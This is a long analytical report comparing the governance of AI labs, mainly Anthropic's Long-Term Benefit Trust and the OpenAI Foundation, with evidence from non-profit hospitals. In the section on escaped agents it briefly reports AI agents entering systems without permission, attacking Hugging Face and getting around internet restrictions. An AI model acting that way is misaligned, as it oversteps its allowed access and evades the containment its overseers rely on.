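The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but its directors can. Hastings, the lead independent director, holds a small number of shares, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering. Financial Express also reports a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. These sums may not matter much to rich men, and Hastings could not take the charitable fund's gains for himself. Still, Anthropic could easily have barred members of the safety committee from buying shares, which would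 have removed an obvious reason to doubt them.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic issued the founders' Class F share just before it completed its November 2026 offering. The share guaranteed the founders a majority of the general vote just as the public became able to buy stock. In 2023, by contrast, they had been handing power over the board to outsiders. After the listing, the Trust formally had a majority of the board seats, but the founders were in a much stronger position relative to it.

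The founders' majority does protect Anthropic from some of the usual pressures on a public company. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could not easily refuse Elon Musk's high offer. At Anthropic, a bidder could buy every share on the market and still lose a general vote. The founders and the Trust's directors can also accept a bad quarter without worrying that shareholders will replace them.

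Suppliers are harder to ignore. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate, although revenue had grown by 47% since the previous quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's return to an operating loss to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. A director who wants to delay a model for a year has to explain how Anthropic will pay these bills without the revenue from that model.

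Anthropic could pay these commitments for now. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the roughly $79 billion from its public offering, it has about three times what it owes in the coming year. This makes Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, somewhat more credible. He added that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic can probably afford a long delay now, but it will find one much harder to afford when the other $825 billion comes due.

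Outsiders should also learn more about the company. Gadinis expects investors to ask many more questions, and Anthropic to answer some of them to win their confidence. Anthropic must now publish its finances regularly, which should at least show when a delay has cost it money. Shareholders have less reason to ask whether the trustees raised a safety objection that cost the company nothing.

### The Trust and the OpenAI Foundation compared

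OpenAI and Anthropic have made nearly opposite choices about the bodies that supervise them.

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | None | Owns about a fifth of the company |
| Overlap with the company's board | No current trustee is a director | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards |
| Choice of directors | Three alone, and a fourth with the committee's consent | All of them |
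| Power to stop a release | Only if four of the company's directors agree | Its safety committee can halt one |
| Information | Reports from the company, including safety reports before a release | The same information as the company's directors for the safety committee's chair, and a right to borrow staff, models and research |
| Power to remove the chief executive | Only through the directors, and it may lack a fourth vote | Can replace the whole board, which can then dismiss him |
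| Who can override it | The founders and employees together | Only the Foundation's own board can give up its special rights |

On paper, OpenAI's Foundation binds its company more tightly than Anthropic's trust does. If the two bodies had equally independent members, the Foundation would clearly be stronger.

The independence of its trustees is Anthropic's strongest advantage in this comparison. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they would not be overruling their own decisions if they opposed the company. They also do not lose money by opposing it. An outsider who cares about safety would do best with a combination of Anthropic's trustees and the Foundation's powers, which neither lab has offered.

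Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation both have trouble getting information, but the problem is worse at Anthropic. Trustees with other full-time jobs see the reports the company writes for them and would struggle to notice what a report leaves out. The Foundation can at least borrow people who have worked on the model.

### Should the founders have the last word?

Anthropic's defence of its structure rests largely on its seven founders, whom it describes in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together, and The Straits Times notes that they have stayed united for five years in an industry where founders often fall out. They share power equally, so Amodei cannot decide alone as Musk can at SpaceX. They did not have to create a Trust. Founder control is also common: according to data that Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies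 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Most founders who keep control this way give outsiders no board seats to fill on their own.

This defence works well against the complaint that Anthropic has been unfair to its investors, who could read the terms before they bought, but it is a weaker argument for trusting Anthropic with dangerous technology. The Trust was supposed to supervise the people who run the company. Those people now elect three directors, have a say over a fourth, and can overrule the Trust if enough of their own employees agree. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column on the prospectus, objects that shareholders must have faith that seven founders "will always do the right thing for humanity". People who own no shares have to rely on the founders too, and unlike shareholders they can't get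 out by selling.

The founders have a lot of money at stake as well. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and kept a holding worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. This does not prove bad faith, and somebody with $4 billion may not care much about another billion. But even a founder who plans to donate most of their equity has a reason to want the share price to rise, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

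The balance of power will shift when the founders leave. Their Class F share disappears once fewer than three of them have been left in the founders' company for 90 days, while the Trust's share does not expire. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that a hostile investor cannot replace all the shareholders' directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

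So the Trust is weakest while the founders are in charge and strongest after they leave. This design is good if the main danger is that their successors will care less about the mission. But the founders have warned that dangerous AI may be only a few years away. If they are right, Anthropic will make its most important decisions while they can still outvote or outlast the people who are supposed to check them.

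## Do mission-bound labs act differently from their rivals?

The legal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic allow their leaders to put safety ahead of profit but rarely force them to. Comparing these two labs with Google, Meta and xAI may show whether the mission changes what a lab does. A lab could act on its mission by declining to build some systems, as well as by building others more carefully, so the comparison has to start with the labs' work on making AI more capable.

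### Are they building the same thing?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 took the lead in March 2023 and kept it for almost a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Since then, the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

On Epoch's scores, OpenAI took the lead ten times between September 2024 and June 2026, and Google took it twice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have set a record in February 2026 if OpenAI had not released a model that scored 0.3 points higher on the same day. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Gaps that small are well within the margin of error, and Epoch revises old scores when it adds tests, so a count of records is only a rough measure.

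The table shows one model from each of the five labs in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 14-point gap is roughly 12 months.

| Lab | Model | Score | Gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 161.0 | Negligible |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 155.1 | 5 months |
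| Meta | Muse Spark (April) | 154.6 | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta (April) | 148.9 | 11 months |

Google had nearly caught up by October, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, rank Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first. Neither mission-bound lab has chosen to stay slightly behind the frontier, and OpenAI has pushed it forward more often than anyone else.

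The labs also sell their models in much the same way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 first and cut its price by a fifth, to $8 per million tokens (short chunks of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. Google charged less than both for Gemini 4 Carbon. Google also sells Anthropic's new model through its cloud service, as do Amazon and Microsoft.

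PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists the financial firms Jump Trading and Balyasny among the users of Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* reports that Google recommends Argon for finance, coding, legal work, cybersecurity and science. Helping a trading firm isn't wrong, but a lab hardly needs a public mission to do it. OpenAI has even adopted advertising, the business that made Google and Meta rich. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher warned that adverts in a chatbot could manipulate its users. OpenAI says the adverts do not affect ChatGPT's answers.

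### Keeping dangerous models off the market

The labs might still differ in what they refuse to sell. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for an unrestricted release. In June it offered the public Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend that model too, on national security grounds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, reports these events in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies.

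OpenAI later adopted a similar policy. According to the newsletter The Signal (2026), it reserved Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities for a vetted group at the start of September, within hours of Anthropic limiting Mythos 5.1 to verified researchers. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.

Google did much the same, although its legal form includes no mission. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google first gave Argon to selected "cyber defenders" and took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. The general release followed a couple of weeks later.

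Anthropic deserves some credit for going first, because it gave up sales that a less careful lab might have made. Its example may also have influenced Google, which would support the founders' hope that a safety-minded leader can set standards for others. But Google had its own reasons. A company whose model helped criminals break into hospitals would face lawsuits and furious politicians, and the government had by then shown that it was willing to suspend a model. Vetted security firms are also good customers. The restrictions are good evidence that these labs take hacking seriously, but they provide little evidence about the effect of legal form, because a conventional company adopted them too.

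### How outside experts grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute has published the most detailed recent comparison of safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, then graded the companies from A to F against a fixed standard. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged their grades.

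| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score (an A is 4.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

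None of the four other companies, which are Chinese or French, scored above 0.9. The two mission-bound labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, came first and second, which seems to favor their structures, but Google finished only 0.27 points behind OpenAI, a smaller gap than the 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest gap among the top four, 0.69, is between Google and Meta, both conventional companies.

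The comparison is also partly circular. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so OpenAI and Anthropic can earn marks for having the structures whose effect is in question. Without the governance area, the letter grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google. Anthropic is still clearly ahead, but OpenAI's lead over Google almost disappears.

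The grades also depend heavily on disclosure, which is valuable in itself but isn't the same as safety. The Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A secretive company that tests its models well could therefore score worse than an open one that tests them badly. This probably helps Anthropic, which publishes the behaviour it wants from its models and the standing instructions it gives them.

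**Testing before release.** The three leaders all got a C+ for risk assessment and share the same weaknesses. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much it would help a person do serious harm. Almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed, and where outsiders did test models for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies offered to pay them. Only OpenAI explained when outside testing happened relative to its own use of a model, and the testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. That delay looks worse since the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was running itself.

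Legal form does not separate the labs on existential safety either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest, mainly because they publish more safety research and support outside researchers. The experts found no explicit strategy for controlling highly advanced AI at any of the three, and one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy, which fits their claim to be more accountable. Google and Meta disclosed some details to the Institute or have related procedures, such as an anonymous hotline. But the reviewers thought that OpenAI's record, like Google's and Meta's, did not match its policy. One example was OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had reportedly opposed a plan for adult content, though Ta Nea reports that OpenAI gave a different reason.

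**Harm to users.** OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, partly because families have filed lawsuits linking chatbots to suicides. One suit alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Meta did worse after a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety, and xAI failed because people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Anthropic got a B-, although some of its lead may come from its customers, since a chatbot is less likely to harm a trading firm than a lonely teenager.

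The law probably explains some of the similarities. Five of the nine companies, including all three leaders, published or updated fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. When the law requires a safety policy, it is hard to tell which companies would have written one anyway.

### The promise to pause

A rich lab can take any of these measures, such as publishing a policy or hiring testers, without giving up much. A lab's priorities are easier to see when safety requires giving up money, time or its competitive position.

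Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will have as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, it included an unconditional pledge to pause. The new policy commits the company only to consider a pause, and the decision now depends partly on what its competitors are doing. One of the Index's reviewers said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

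Pausing alone would be one of the most expensive things a lab could do, so the pledge was a good test of whether a mission-bound lab would keep a promise that an ordinary company would not. But ordinary companies that had made similar promises retreated too. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI left itself room to relax its requirements if competitors behaved differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement.

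Anthropic can reasonably defend the change with its original argument for competing, that stopping would only leave the frontier to less careful labs. But this argument applies equally at every level of danger, so a lab that accepts it will always have a reason to keep going as long as a less careful one is close behind.

Conditional promises also fail predictably. If Anthropic will stop only when OpenAI does, and OpenAI only when Anthropic does, both can keep their word and never stop. Competition explains the retreat well, because labs with quite different structures all faced it and made the same choice, including Anthropic and OpenAI despite their missions.

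### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best evidence that Anthropic acts differently from its rivals is its dispute with the US military. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. xAI, by contrast, has promised to deploy its systems for the military "without ideological constraints".

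Anthropic lost an important customer over this decision, which is hard to explain as legal compliance because the government itself was making the demand. Concern for its public image is a more plausible motive. Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab, and giving in would have upset its employees and some of its customers. But that kind of reputation can also help a lab keep to its mission, because a lab that hires people who will object to certain uses of its product makes it harder for itself to allow those uses.

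Anthropic gave up a contract to keep its restrictions, but they still allow a great deal, and the company still does military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses, and all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. During the American campaign against Iran, reporters asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

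There is also no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust played a part in the refusal. The company's leaders seem to have made the decision themselves. Similar leaders at an ordinary company might have done the same, though more powerful shareholders could have made it harder.

### Closed teams and resignations

According to a careers blog, OpenAI has closed four safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the company dissolved the Preparedness team right before the Hugging Face attack. Members of a closed team may go on doing similar work elsewhere in the company. The number of safety staff and their share of the computing power would be more useful, but neither figure is available.

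Even so, four closures look bad for a lab that promises to be careful. The first came when the non-profit's board still had full authority over the business, which undermines the idea that the recapitalisation caused the problem.

Staff at Anthropic have complained as well. A safety researcher who left in February 2026 wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values" govern what people do. Ta Nea took his departure to mean that even a company founded on self-restraint struggles to resist the pull of profit. Later that year, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and he said that neither company was acting responsibly. Sharma and Monalisa write in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that researchers still at Anthropic publicly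 echoed some of his concerns.

Coxon's testimony carries some weight because he had worked on capabilities at both mission-bound labs. But he had not done such work at Google or Meta, so his testimony can't show that the mission-bound labs are worse. People willing to resign over AI safety may also prefer to work at labs that claim to care about it, so a mission-bound lab could have more such resignations than its rivals even if it behaves better.

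### Escaped agents, pauses and delays

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the largest of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached systems they had no permission to enter. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI disclosed others only afterwards. Anthropic admitted in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). An agent at Alibaba, a conventional Chinese company, also acted without permission, and the Safety Index's reviewers thought the company had handled this properly.

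These cases cannot show which kind of lab has more accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic run some of the most capable agents, so they have more opportunities for something to go wrong. They may also look harder for incidents, or disclose more of them. But their missions clearly did not lead them to take the basic precautions that would have kept the agents contained.

Both labs then slowed some of their work:

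- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- OpenAI stopped most other work with its most capable models in late September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
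- OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the biggest commercial sacrifice of these. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but instead had no new flagship until GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after both Anthropic and Google had launched theirs. That delay mattered because the market leader usually changes every couple of months.

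The pauses are harder to credit to the mission. By August it was widely known that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. California announced an investigation in early September, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A car maker with no special mission would also stop production for a while if its brakes had failed in public. The labs deserve more credit for pausing before an accident than after one.

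Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If OpenAI's delay counts as evidence of good conduct, Meta's must also count to some degree, although Zuckerberg had an interest in saying this and outsiders can't easily check whether the model was also late for ordinary reasons.

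### Who would slow down first?

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies would all have to stop together, across several countries including China, on terms that outsiders could verify. None offered to move first, or said exactly what would trigger a pause and who would decide when it was over.

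Employees went further than their employers. In July, more than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter organised by staff at frontier labs that asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Four days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and others had published a letter in favour of models that anyone can download and modify. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that a managed slowdown could make the few companies at the frontier indispensable, because they would help write the rules. This is a fair warning about motives, since a lab already ahead may lose little from a slowdown that binds everyone, and may even gain if the rules keep new competitors out.

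Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, was the most prominent appeal to slow AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic promised to do only the first on its own. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match that promise, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

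On this question, the two mission-bound labs took a different position from Meta. Outside evaluators could also make a practical difference, because they might notice things that a company's own reports leave out. But Musk, who runs a conventional company, also agreed with Amodei. And less than two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which was more capable, faster and cheaper than the previous version. The release was consistent with his call for a coordinated slowdown rather than a unilateral one, but Anthropic would have done the same if he had never written the essay.

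By the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had all signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to stronger internal controls and monitoring. The accord is therefore another promise that does not distinguish the labs with a public purpose from those without one.

### AI Now's comparison of three companies

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, asks whether the business structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic affect what the companies do. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the technology industry, published the comparison in November 2026. Lévesque reviews the three structures, assesses the companies' practices and considers ways to enforce their missions. She can compare structures across the companies and also over time, because OpenAI has changed its form.

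Lévesque finds that the three companies' stated aims are very similar. Google DeepMind's stated mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", would fit in Anthropic's charter. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of their financial interests. She attributes this to the cost of the work. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so it has to keep investors interested.

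Most of the evidence supports a milder version of this conclusion. The labs race for the same records, match each other's prices and abandoned similar pledges at about the same time. But "any" tension is too strong, since Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over its restrictions and OpenAI missed a release date because a model was not safe enough. A critic can always say that these decisions served the companies' finances in the long run by protecting their reputations, but if every costly decision is explained that way, no conduct could show that a mission mattered.

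The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call what Lévesque describes "amoral drift". They predict that market pressure will slowly destroy a company's social mission even if its founders were sincere. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far, and cites the reversal of Altman's dismissal. The theory fits the pause pledges fairly well, but it does not explain why Google, which had no such mission, received safety grades so close to OpenAI's.

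### What can five labs show?

Five labs is a small sample. If legal form made no difference, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have had a one in ten chance of taking the top two places in the Safety Index, since there are ten ways to pick two labs from five. Including the four Chinese and French companies would cut the chance to one in 36, but those companies also differ from the American ones in laws, language and funding.

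A bigger problem is that the labs chose their own structures. Idris reports in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* that only 4% of AI start-ups adopt a structure that gives weight to social interests. Founders who do are probably more worried about AI than most, and would probably run a more careful company under any legal form. When Anthropic behaves well, its Trust may be the reason, or its founders' concern about AI may explain both the Trust and the good behavior.

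Comparing DeepMind with OpenAI helps to separate the effect of founders' attitudes from that of legal structure. DeepMind's founders were worried about AI early on and tried to get a special legal structure, but failed. DeepMind now scores almost as well as OpenAI in areas other than governance. This suggests that the attitudes of the people in charge, together with Google's money and its fear of scandal, can achieve about as much as OpenAI's structure has.

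xAI had nearly the opposite history. Law scholars Fan and Nguyen write that concerns about safety also lay behind its original corporate structure, so it was not simply a conventional company from the start. It dropped its public benefit status within about a year, and in 2026 it got the lowest grade of the five. That status evidently did not make xAI a careful lab, but it may never have had much chance to, since the person in charge could abandon it so easily. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on AI companies, says that legal form decides who has authority over safety but "never directs how that authority is used". DeepMind and xAI are good illustrations of his point.

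The labs also affect each other, which makes any comparison less reliable. If Anthropic's policies persuade Google to be more careful, Anthropic will look less distinctive because it succeeded. Labs can also follow a bad example, as the reviewer who blamed Anthropic for weakening safety policies across the industry believed they had. Comparing the labs at a single moment cannot reveal either effect.

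OpenAI's change of legal form seems to offer a better test, because the company otherwise stayed roughly the same. Its overall grade in the Safety Index fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while Google's stayed at C. But OpenAI's summer score was just short of a C+, and the text of that edition still lists its grade as C+. The Institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions. Meta's grade rose over the same period without any change in its legal form.

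OpenAI's larger decisions don't fit a simple story of decline. It launched ChatGPT and closed its Superalignment team while the non-profit was fully in charge, then stopped training its best models and shelved a flagship after becoming a public benefit corporation. But by then its models had become far more dangerous and its agents had just broken into another company, so a lab with almost any structure would have been under pressure to stop.

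## What do other non-profits show about competing with companies?

American hospitals offer a far larger sample than five AI labs. Charities, companies and local governments run thousands of them, often in the same city and for similar patients. Non-profits deliver about two-thirds of US hospital care, according to *The governance costs of hospitals without owners* (Brookings, 2026). Like the mission-bound labs, non-profit hospitals rely mainly on sales, since they receive fewer donations and less volunteer work than most charities.

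### California's offer to hospitals

In 1990 California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It then received an extra payment for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more of these patients.

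*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) used this change to test two ideas about non-profits. If the ban on distributing profits weakens the motive to chase money, as Hansmann's trust argument implies, non-profits should have responded less than companies. And if the people who run non-profits are more altruistic, non-profits should have spent more of the new money on the poor.

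Neither prediction held up among the 397 hospitals Duggan followed. Non-profit and for-profit hospitals both drew Medicaid patients away from public hospitals, whose share of these patients fell from over 42% to 29% in five years. Uninsured patients did not bring the daily payment, and private hospitals left more of them to public hospitals, whose share of the uninsured rose from 38% to 48%. Duggan found no statistically significant difference between the two types of private hospital.

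Non-profit and for-profit hospitals also used the money in much the same way. For every $100 of extra payments, net worth rose by $85 at non-profits and $100 at for-profits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both put most of the money into financial assets. Public hospitals couldn't save theirs, because local governments cut their subsidies by about as much as the state paid.

This is good evidence because the state changed the incentive for all the hospitals at once. But Duggan measured how hospitals reacted to the new incentive, and the non-profits may already have been doing more for the poor before it. Saving a windfall also isn't necessarily selfish, since a hospital may need the money in a bad year. Still, non-profit hospitals seem to have kept saving extra money. Tradeoffs' *How charitable are nonprofit hospitals* (2023) describes research on the years 2012 to 2019,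 in which non-profit hospitals added $1.73 to their cash reserves for every extra dollar of profit, while their charity care fell by an average of $300,000 per hospital.

### Billing for a more expensive illness

Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*, studied "upcoding", a practice closer to cheating. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals according to the diagnosis, and upcoding means moving a patient into a better-paid category. Doctors often find it hard to tell pneumonia from certain other respiratory infections, but a hospital earned about $2,000 more if the diagnosis was one of those other infections.

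*Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (2001), the earlier version of their paper, reports that between 1989 and 1996 the share of patients with these illnesses in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at non-profits, 23 at for-profit hospitals and 37 at hospitals that had converted from non-profit to for-profit. Some of the increase may have been legitimate, but it is hard to see why the more lucrative kind of infection should have become common so much faster among patients at for-profit hospitals.

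Hansmann's argument fits this evidence better than the evidence from California. The insurer could not easily check the diagnosis, and for-profit hospitals, whose owners could keep the gains, exploited this more. However, Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that non-profits in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as much as the for-profit hospitals around them. A non-profit's restraint therefore seems to have depended on which hospitals it competed with. Upcoding fell sharply after 1996, when hospitals faced lawsuits and bad publicity, so the threat of being sued restrained hospitals that had done little to restrain themselves.

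### Non-profits with for-profit neighbours

Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols's article *Hospital ownership and medical services* (2009) examines whether a non-profit hospital offers different services when more of the hospitals nearby are companies. The working paper behind it, *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007), covers 45 services at urban hospitals from 1988 to 2005. It compares markets where companies had more than 15% of the business with markets where they had less than 10%, after adjusting for hospital size, local incomes and many other factors.

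| Service | Usual profitability | Change in a non-profit's likelihood of offering it in a more for-profit market |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | High | 5.8 percentage points higher |
| Open-heart surgery | High | 4.8 points higher |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | 5.9 points lower |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | 6.0 points lower |

Home health care is a useful check because its profitability changed. When it was lucrative, from about 1993 to 1997, non-profits in markets with more for-profits were more likely to offer it than non-profits elsewhere. When it became less profitable, they also cut back more.

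Non-profits offered less psychiatric emergency care where companies offered little, but they should have offered more if they were trying to meet whatever needs the market left unmet. Horwitz and Nichols think the best explanation is that companies take the profitable patients, so non-profits lose the income they were using to pay for unprofitable care. Non-profit managers may care about psychiatric patients as much as before, but they have to cover their costs.

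Companies might have opened where profitable services were already in demand. The detailed adjustments make this explanation less likely, but a stricter comparison of changes within each city over time supported the result only weakly. Horwitz and Nichols (2011), in *Rural Hospital Ownership*, found the same pattern in rural areas.

The argument that a safety-minded lab should join the race rests on its founders' hope that it would do the work their rivals neglected. The hospital evidence suggests that a charity surrounded by companies tends to do less of that work, even if its leaders have become no greedier. Like psychiatric emergency care in a hospital, expensive safety research on a model that already sells well is an obvious candidate for cuts.

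Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, used Californian data from 2001 to 2011 to test whether non-profits behave better when they face less competition. They found no evidence that non-profits were more likely than companies to give more charity care, or to offer more unprofitable services, when competition fell. This is a problem for any lab that blames its rivals for its own lack of caution. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that competition, profit and speed all push AI development away from safety. They may be right about the direction, but a lab with one fewer competitor wouldn't necessarily spend the extra money on safety.

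### Does ownership matter after all?

Later research has found larger differences between non-profit and for-profit hospitals than Duggan did. Horwitz and Nichols found that rural non-profit hospitals were more likely than for-profit ones to offer unprofitable services and responded less to changes in a service's profitability. Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines than nonprofit* reports a similar difference among urban hospitals between 2004 and 2019. The difference persisted through major changes in health policy, including the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

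The evidence on charity care is less clear. Using raw figures for 2018, Becker's Hospital Review's *Despite tax breaks, nonprofit hospitals not matching charity care of for-profit counterparts* reports that non-profits gave $2.30 of charity care for every $100 they spent, while for-profit hospitals gave $3.80. The Brookings researchers instead matched hospitals of similar size, patients and teaching role between 2012 and 2017, and found that non-profits gave about 36% more. Matching better isolates the effect of ownership. But charity care is only a few per cent of a hospital's expenses, so a 36% difference in it is small relative to the hospital's total spending.

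The same matched non-profits invested 104% more in land and buildings and held about six times as much cash. Some of those buildings presumably help patients, but the researchers point out that without owners to question each project, it is hard to tell "mission-driven growth and empire building" apart. The same difficulty arises when an AI lab says its next data centre is for the benefit of humanity.

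Non-profits seem to have a clearer advantage in hospice care, where Healthcare Brew's *Study* (2024) reports that they outperformed for-profit providers. Dying patients can't easily compare hospices or complain afterwards, so Hansmann would expect non-profit status to help most here.

#### When a non-profit converts

Hospitals that change form are the nearest equivalent to OpenAI's recapitalisation. They often convert because they are in financial trouble, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) avoids this problem by using state laws that made conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. These laws changed the chance of conversion for reasons unrelated to any one hospital's finances.

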